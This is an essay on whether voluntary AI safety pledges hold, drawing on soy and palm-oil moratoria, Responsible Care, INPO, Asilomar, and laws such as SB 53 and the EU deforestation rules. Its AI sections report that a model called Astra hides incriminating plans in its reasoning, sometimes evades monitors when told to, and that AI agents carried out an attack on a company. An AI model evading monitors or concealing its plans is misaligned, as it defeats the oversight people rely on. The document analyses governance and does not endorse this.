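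Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had made that kind of monitoring one of its main protections. It considered the release safe partly because Astra seemed much less inclined than Sol to misbehave.

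Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this was enough, because OpenAI had not written down in advance what would be enough. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It drew up the safeguards during the slowdown, tested them and judged them sufficient. A soy farmer could not have regained access to the traders by redefining cleared land, though Cargill did something close to that when it changed its own cut-off date.

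The restart of the large run raises a similar doubt, because OpenAI resumed training future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra itself was Critical. It had strengthened security by then, so it may well have followed its rules, but a strict reader of "halt further development" would have expected OpenAI to reach its conclusion about Astra before it resumed training.

The length of the pause is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would be willing to wait. If the engineering took a month, a company willing to wait only a month would have behaved the same way as one willing to hold the model back for as long as necessary. But OpenAI did keep at least part of its promise when it came due and did not invoke its competitor clause in any of its announcements about Astra, which is better evidence than a policy document alone.

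OpenAI has announced that it will revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training, but it gave no date. It was still using the same definition of Critical when it released Astra, so it did not change the threshold to allow the release. The next pause will be much easier to judge if the revised framework specifies in advance what OpenAI must have in place before it resumes work on a Critical model. If the revision removes the halt, the August pause may have been the only one of its kind.

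### Anthropic reaches the threshold it had rewritten

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising its own policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require it. It changed its threshold for AI-accelerated research in April and July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May.

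The July wording, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, which is a higher bar than it sounds because gains in AI multiply. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a model effectively gets 3 × 3 = 9 times the resources. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, giving 9 × 9 = 81 times the resources. Anthropic also made the threshold harder to cross by specifying that it would not count as met if AI was greatly speeding up the research but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic said it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, which had proved difficult to define.

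Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past. In the 10 November version, which announced that it had met the threshold, it deleted a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected the acceleration.

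Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, complete records of AI development with AI checking them for threats, thorough tests of the models' alignment, better testing of safeguards, and externally reviewed reports on all of this. Much of that work was already under way as part of the roadmap. Anthropic recommends stricter measures, including security against state-backed thieves, but won't commit to taking them alone. The market also didn't seem to fit either situation in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Anthropic had strong competitors close behind, and in July none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had scored above a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

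Williams and Freund explain that the research threshold in version 3.0 closely resembled the highest one in the previous version. If Anthropic had kept that version, it would probably have had to pause in November unless it had the required safeguards ready. It withdrew its promise to pause less than nine months earlier.

Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which combines proposals for AI legislation with voluntary steps by Anthropic. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when the company updated its policy page two days later (Anthropic, 2026), so Anthropic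 was not obliged to pause but was using the freedom it had reserved in April.

The pause is too new to judge. Anthropic had released its latest models only three weeks earlier, so it may not have had another one ready to sell. A company can also halt general release while still training stronger models and using them for its own research. That would fit Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, in which Anthropic planned to automate its research and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. But he also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and within five weeks it had slowed down in at least one respect.

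### Do companies pause only when it is cheap?

Forest and AI companies both seem to have kept their promises while the burden was manageable, and changed or abandoned them when it grew or was about to grow.

| Promise | Likely cost of keeping it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium before 2026 | Low for most traders | Kept it for almost 20 years |
| Soy Moratorium from January 2026 | Loss of valuable tax benefits | Left, in the case of most large traders |
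| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Put them in place and maintained them |
| Anthropic's pause at higher levels | Possibly a long delay while rivals advanced | Withdrew the promise before it came due |
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | A few weeks and more monitoring | Kept it at least in part |

The soy traders were able to refuse beans from newly cleared land for almost two decades because other land could supply plenty of soy. An AI company has no such substitute for its best model. Each month of delay gives rivals time to catch up or move ahead, so a long pause is almost always expensive for an AI company.

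Calling a promise affordable just because the company kept it would be circular reasoning, which is a risk here. OpenAI has not published what its pause cost. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July incident alone was probably worth $4 million to $15 million, but the delay to OpenAI's research may have cost far more. If it did, the Astra case is stronger evidence of restraint than it appears in the table.

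Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this pattern less well. The company refused to drop two limits on military use even though it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. The difference may be that losing the Pentagon's business would not slow Anthropic's research, whereas a long pause would threaten its place among the leading developers.

The timing also differs. The Consumer Goods Forum replaced its pledge after missing the deadline, and the soy traders left once the tax law was in force, but Anthropic changed its commitment in advance, based on a forecast. An AI company can tell from its own test results, months ahead, that it is approaching a threshold, so it can rewrite a promise before anyone can accuse it of breaking it. If no pause commitments are on record as broken, that may be only because companies removed the ones they expected to break.

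Anthropic's current pause could count strongly against this explanation. If a rival releases a clearly better model in the coming months and Anthropic still holds its own back until the safeguards are ready, it will have made a large sacrifice that no promise required. If it resumes releases within weeks, or as soon as a competitor moves ahead, its behaviour will look much like the soy traders'.

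## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding law or delay it?

A company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, but it loses much less under a law that makes everyone hold back. In the earlier example of ten firms, each gains by dropping out of a pledge, but all ten would be better off with a binding law than with no restraint at all. So an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to act alone.

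Supporters argue that pledges help bring about binding laws, because companies work out methods and collect data that lawmakers can use, and companies that have already paid to comply want their rivals to pay too. Critics argue that pledges give governments a reason to wait, because a minister can point to them as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem. Both could be right, since the same pledge might delay a law for ten years and then supply much of its text.

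### What the EU Deforestation Regulation requires

The European Union's Deforestation Regulation became law in June 2023. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if the producer obeyed local law and nobody has cleared forest on the land they come from since 31 December 2020. The first company to put the goods on the EU market must collect the coordinates of every plot, assess the risk of a breach and file a statement with the authorities.

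The EU's deforestation law bars importers from bringing in soy grown on Brazilian forest cleared in 2021, even if the farmer had a permit. It allows soy from land cleared in 2015, although the Soy Moratorium did not. The law also protects only forest, which leaves out much of the Cerrado.

Unlike the pledges, the law has penalties. Authorities can seize goods, and each country must set its maximum fine to at least 4% of a company's yearly turnover in the EU.

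### What it took from the pledges

Like the Soy Moratorium, the EU uses a cut-off date, satellite images and farm boundaries. The EU's cut-off date is the end of 2020, when the first big corporate pledges came due.

However, the duty to investigate suppliers came from an earlier law, the EU's 2010 ban on illegally logged timber. Lawmakers also declined to treat voluntary certificates as proof, so a company can use a certificate as evidence but must still do its own checks.

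The pledges' failure probably contributed as much to the EU regulation as their methods did. In October 2020, as the corporate deadlines were expiring, the European Parliament asked for binding rules and argued that voluntary schemes had not stopped deforestation. The European Commission proposed the regulation a year later.

That history also gives the critics some support. The EU regulated timber in 2010, the same year the Consumer Goods Forum made its pledge, but took until 2023 to regulate soy and cocoa. The pledges may have made the wait easier to defend. But satellite data and farm registries were much poorer in 2010, and exporting countries would have objected then as they did later, so the EU might have waited anyway.

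### Two postponements

The pledges produced some companies that wanted a law. Nestlé and Ferrero, which had spent years tracing their supplies, opposed a second delay in 2025. But the chocolate maker Mondelez, which also had a pledge, asked for more time. European farming and forestry groups wanted weaker rules, and the governments of Brazil, Indonesia and the United States also objected. Both delays went through against the wishes of the companies that were ready to comply.

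| Decision | Main stated reason | Start for large and medium companies | Start for most micro and small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law, June 2023 | | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| First delay, December 2024 | Trading partners and companies were not ready | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Second delay, December 2025 | The computer system might not cope, and the rules needed simplifying | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

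In October 2025 the Commission proposed keeping the date for larger companies but enforcing the rules leniently for the first six months. National governments and the Parliament insisted on a full year's delay and a review of the rules. The certification company SCS Global Services reports in *EUDR 2026* (3BL Media, 2026) that the May review kept the December date and estimated a 75% fall in compliance costs. SCS sells services to companies that have to comply, so it has an interest in telling them the date is firm.

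A third delay now looks very unlikely. On 8 December, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026) still gave 30 December as the start date. Some smaller firms already covered by the old timber rules must also comply from that day. The regulation cannot keep any shipments out of Europe until then, three and a half years after it became law.

The EU regulation has already affected the pledges, though not always for the better. Cargill used the EU's later cut-off date to relax its own. But once the regulation applies, the exception in the Mato Grosso tax law should let traders keep their tax benefits while refusing soy from land cleared after 2020, at least for soy sold to Europe.

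### How company policies became state law

The AI companies' frameworks turned into law much faster. California made such documents compulsory two years after the first one appeared.

California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom then signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

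SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The documents companies had been publishing since 2023 covered much the same topics. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that it and other leading developers already did what the bill required. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, calls the law an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the state can enforce.

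This is good evidence that pledges can lead to law but also limit what the law demands. A California Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Lobbying weakened it further, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Once companies had frameworks, legislators could make those compulsory and claim to have acted, without passing the ban on dangerous releases that the industry had fought. Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have survived without the frameworks.

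New York went through something similar. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace the ban with rules much like California's. Illinois has since enacted its own law on frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

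### What the laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce major risks; signatories of the code write a framework covering four named risks |
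| Left to the company | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and how much risk to accept | Much the same | Most thresholds and safeguards, subject to review by the Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A fine of $1 million would hardly trouble the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes.

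The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must find another way to show compliance. Signatories must also assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, whether or not their own policies had covered them.

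All three laws apply only to the most advanced models. California's threshold is 10^26 computing operations in training. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at a tenth of that level, 10^25 (DLA Piper, 2025).

### Bound by rules of its own choosing

Suppose one company writes in its framework that outside testers will have 30 days with every new model, and another writes that it will consult outsiders "where appropriate". If the first gives its testers only 20 days and the second uses no outside testers, only the first has clearly broken SB 53, even though its model had far more outside testing.

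Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks therefore fixes a weakness of voluntary promises, since a state can fine a company for ignoring what it wrote. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less in the framework. JBS faced the same incentive when it replaced its climate "commitment" with an "ambition".

Companies can also change their own rules. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to publish important changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of making them. That wording would let OpenAI loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and tell the public four weeks later. SB 53 sets the same 30-day limit.

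A company can also choose which of its promises go into the legal document. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the one California requires, and it keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. The promise to halt development of a model at the Critical level, which OpenAI at least partly kept with Astra, is in the older document. The newer one defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words but has no equivalent rule. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so California could try to enforce both. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

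### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed xAI's missed deadline, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

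OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could, but admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability. This kind of law is also limited because the company that wrote the rule can claim to know best what it meant.

The Midas Project made its second complaint in September, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework set out risk tiers from one to three, but the company assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said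 the law had asked little of OpenAI: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards. It also said the foundation of its approach was the Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra Critical.

That answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, where a reader can work out that "Critical" means tier three. It does not work for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not rate. SB 53 requires companies to summarize the risk assessments they make under their frameworks, and OpenAI states in its framework that it estimates the risk of losing control of its models. A model reaches tier two for this risk if it performs roughly as well as a human expert on long projects and can "reliably evade detection". In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes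 evaded its monitors when told to try. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to decide whether Astra evaded them often enough to come close to meeting the "reliably" standard.

But OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and never plainly promised to publish a tier for each model. The Midas Project has a strong case that OpenAI left out something the law was meant to make public, but a weaker case that it broke an exact promise.

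### How California responded

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the first complaint, and it does not appear to have ruled publicly on the second. About two weeks after that second complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, but in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

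SB 53, California's first AI safety law, was of little use after hundreds of AI agents attacked a company for two and a half days. State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack hurt nobody. When California later filed a complaint against OpenAI in November, the title page cited older state laws, not SB 53.

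"Trust but verify" also depends on the state getting the evidence. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

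*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. The missing tiers and the unreported attack have at least exposed two specific gaps for legislators to close.

### What AI executives asked for in 2026

A month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 14 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating a treaty with China to slow AI development.

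Dario Amodei of Anthropic made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. That is a fair worry about expensive paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but it applies poorly to the waiting period, which would mostly slow down the companies in the lead.

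Congress had three major AI proposals before it on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
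| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when models harm third parties in unintended ways |

None of them is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until about July 2028 to comply. All three go well beyond making companies follow their own frameworks. METR's work at Anthropic is a voluntary precedent for placing evaluators inside companies, but no company had promised to let a government veto its releases. The summer's incidents probably did more than the pledges to bring the idea of a veto before Congress.

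The federal government also gives critics of pledges their best AI example. It has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2026 the White House signed a voluntary accord with several developers, three years after a previous administration secured commitments that were supposed to last until regulation arrived. An administration that dislikes regulation might have passed nothing anyway, but the accord lets it show voters it has done something.

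### Did the lobbying match the statements?

Before 2026, OpenAI's voluntary pledges mostly did not lead it to support binding law. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but the following month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and in 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also became one of the main donors, as an individual, to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation.

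Anthropic's record is more consistent, though it too has tried to weaken a bill. In 2024 it asked California to amend SB 1047 so that the state could not act against developers before any harm happened. It then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It later supported SB 53 and opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour regulation. Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop risky training, which goes further than the power Anthropic asked California to drop.

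OpenAI's position may have changed too, since it has asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. But it asked when California was already investigating the company, and better reporting rules are fairly easy to support. Support for the bills in Congress would be stronger evidence of a change, because those bills could delay a release and would leave stricter state laws in place. A company that wants its rivals held to the same rules should be willing to support such a bill before it knows whose model the regulator will block first.

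## How far can forests serve as a guide to AI?

The twenty-year record of forest pledges can help forecast the fate of AI companies' much newer pledges only if the two kinds of pledge are similar enough.

### Two successes out of six

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being predicted. For example, to estimate how likely a new driver is to crash, an insurer looks up how often drivers of the same age have crashed. This works because the insurer has records of many thousands of drivers and chose the age group without knowing which of them had crashed.

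Forest pledges don't meet either condition. Of the six main pledges, a generous judge might count two as largely kept: the Soy Moratorium until 2026, and Wilmar's palm oil policy, since clearing almost stopped on Indonesian plantations under such pledges. The cattle companies, the Consumer Goods Forum and the New York Declaration's endorsers missed their deadlines, and the Glasgow governments are far from on track to meet theirs. If the six pledges were independent, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The real uncertainty is greater because several pledges involved the same traders, buyers and campaigners.

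Forests were also chosen as the comparison after pledges to protect them had failed. In 2015, when the Soy Moratorium was working well, someone could have used it to argue that voluntary pledges succeed. AI pledges also belong to other reference classes, such as safety schemes in dangerous industries and scientists' agreements to stop risky experiments, which have different success rates.

The forest record is therefore much more useful for suggesting why pledges fail than for estimating how likely a pledge is to fail. Other voluntary schemes offer a way to check those explanations.

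### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so well-run companies suffered for the failings of others. In October 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

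The programme has six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it originally set no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. They graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody during the programme's first decade. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

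King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members polluted less as a result. They used the toxic-release reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally release, then scored each facility by how far above or below that level it was. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

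Members polluted more than non-members at the start, even after adjusting for size and line of business, and improved no faster. In the simpler versions of the analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. This stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore found no sign that the programme helped its members improve, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

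Meanwhile the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused. The same was true of Indonesian palm oil. As in the Indonesian study, comparing members with non-members may understate the programme's benefit. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have drawn public attention to them.

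Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two problems that could explain the result. Poor performers may join a scheme to improve their image, and members may adopt its label without making the changes it requires.

Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* quotes a later study in which members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants owned by non-members. In 2003 the association decided to require every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor of its choice. A 2019 study found that this certification had no discernible effect on emissions. One possible reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system rather than how much it polluted. The result is a reason to doubt that auditors alone can make AI pledges work.

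### Nuclear inspectors and cautious biologists

King and Lenox warn that Responsible Care is a single case, even though their study covers thousands of facilities. They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

INPO inspects its members' plants and gets problems fixed mostly through peer pressure. Its inspections also affect what operators pay for insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which calls the nuclear industry "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives INPO's warnings more force. By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*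 (2019) suggests that this link to a regulator may be why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

The evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Much of it comes from a history by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Because INPO covers the whole US industry, researchers can't compare its members with non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate.

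The best-known example of a voluntary pause comes from biology. In 1974 Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues were worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, mainly those involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this moratorium "universally observed" despite protests from many scientists. Berg (1995) also calls it that, but as an organiser he is not a neutral source.

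Only seven months after the letter appeared in *Science*, a conference met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the research could continue. Participants agreed on strict guidelines, which became official US policy in July 1976. *Pathogen Security* explains that the guidelines banned some experiments and applied to all recombinant DNA work at institutions with federal funding for it. From then on, a biologist who ignored them risked losing that money.

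*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recommends Asilomar as a model for AI and cites Berg's statement that 33 years of experiments had passed without a reported incident. But the lack of reported incidents may mean either that the precautions worked or that the experiments were never very dangerous.

The scientists also had selfish reasons to cooperate. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying they feared public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on their field. But holding back also had drawbacks. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale had complained at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer.

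### What did the successes have that forest pledges lacked?

| Scheme | Who had to change | Who could punish a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | About 40,000 soy farms, under pressure from a few traders | Traders could punish farmers; only buyers could punish traders | Held for almost 20 years, then lost most large traders |
| Responsible Care | About 180 chemical companies | A trade association that expelled nobody | No measurable benefit to emissions |
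| INPO | US nuclear operators | Other operators, an insurer and a regulator | Widely judged a success |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Researchers in a new field | Colleagues, and later the government as funder | Held until the conference |

Both successes had government backing. The nuclear regulator could close a plant, and the biologists' short voluntary pause led to rules tied to federal funding. Brazil's federal government supplied the satellite maps for the Soy Moratorium, but no agency punished traders for leaving it. The state of Mato Grosso eventually punished traders that stayed.

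Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes share pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The moratorium had all of these in its early years, which may be why it did better than most forest pledges. Its collapse suggests that the government must also at least not work against the scheme.

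Competition was also weaker in the successful cases. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, and the biologists mostly competed for discoveries and grants rather than customers. AI companies compete much harder than either group did, so they are less likely to repeat these successes.

A government's signature is not enough by itself. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar conference. The Soviet Union violated it for years with a huge secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have caught this. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know what is happening inside it. INPO's regulator fits that description well.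 The soy working group's satellite monitoring also fits it for farmers, but not for traders.

INPO and Asilomar are famous because people think they worked, so adding them to the sample doesn't produce a fair success rate for voluntary schemes. They are more useful for comparing the conditions under which schemes succeed or fail.

### Which way do the differences push?

AI has far fewer companies to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. The small number of companies should make AI pledges easier to negotiate and check. But each company also matters more, because one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

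The soy traders mostly made farmers change, whereas an AI company that pauses bears the cost itself and so has more reason to abandon its promise. But the promise should be easier to carry out because the company doesn't have to monitor thousands of farmers. A pause is also less likely to create an organised group of opponents like the soy growers who fought the moratorium, though the Pentagon has shown that one powerful customer can cause serious trouble.

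AI pledges are less reliable than forest pledges because outsiders can't inspect an AI company the way they can inspect cleared land. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) describes self-reporting as the "sole accountability mechanism" for AI companies' voluntary commitments. That claim is now too strong, because METR has worked inside Anthropic, though METR needed the company's permission.

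Capability thresholds are also harder to judge than a fixed cut-off date, but pledges about new technology don't always need them. In 1974 nobody could measure how dangerous recombinant DNA was, so Berg's group named the experiments to avoid instead of setting a level of risk. AI companies could make more promises like this, such as never testing hacking agents on computers connected to the internet.

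The possibility of a sudden catastrophe makes partial compliance less valuable, but it also gives AI companies a reason to watch one another, because a disaster at one could ruin the reputation of all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares AI to nuclear power in this respect. A soy trader had less to fear from a rival's supplier clearing another field. However, nuclear and chemical companies organised themselves only after Three Mile Island and Bhopal, and OpenAI's slowdown over Astra also followed an accident, though a much less serious one.

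AI also moves much faster. A forest pledge has to last through decades of elections and price swings, while an AI pledge may need to last only until a law replaces it, much as the biologists' moratorium lasted only until rules were ready. But speed makes pledges harder to evaluate: King and Lenox had ten years of data on one programme, whereas Anthropic changed its scaling policy at least four times in 2026 alone. Speed also makes delayed start dates riskier. Garrett and colleagues warn that a future deadline gives farmers time to clear forest before the rule applies. An AI company may likewise need only a few months to finish a risky training run before a new safeguard becomes compulsory.

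Finally, some AI safeguards help sell the product. A business may pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, whereas soy grown without clearing forest is no better as chicken feed. AI companies should therefore keep promises to add such safeguards more readily than forest companies kept theirs, although they would probably have done much of the work anyway. The same doesn't apply to a promise to pause development, because a pause gives a company nothing extra to sell.

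Because of these differences, AI companies' pledges to maintain everyday safeguards that customers want will probably hold better than the forest record suggests, while their pledges to pause for long periods will probably hold worse.

### Other comparisons with AI

*Expert Assessment* (2025) makes a similar comparison, concluding that because voluntary climate commitments have often achieved little, voluntary commitments may be inadequate for AI too. It covers AI's damage to the environment, where the comparison is strongest because a data centre pollutes in much the same way as any other building. The comparison is weaker for the risk that someone uses a model to make a weapon.

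Von Knebel is more hopeful about what AI can learn from the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and argues that weak standards can be a useful start, because the industry later tightened its own. But the industry took 14 years to require outside certification, and von Knebel accepts that weak AI standards could create a false sense of security.

Some of the more optimistic work draws on successful cases, just as a study of forests in 2026 draws largely on failure. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, which it describes as industries where consortia have been key to improving safety. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) favours voluntary standards for AI because such standards succeeded for earlier digital technologies. However, many digital standards let products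 work together, so a company that ignores them loses customers, while one that ignores a safety pledge may gain customers.

Researchers who have compared ways of governing AI tend to rate self-regulation poorly. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated self-regulation low for both security and likely compliance, and industry-run certification only slightly higher, though both scored well for placing little burden on companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates self-regulation as the weakest of four approaches to governing AI models in use, because several ways of verifying a company's claims need a trusted outsider. That rating assumes there is no independent certifier, so it doesn't apply to a scheme that has one.

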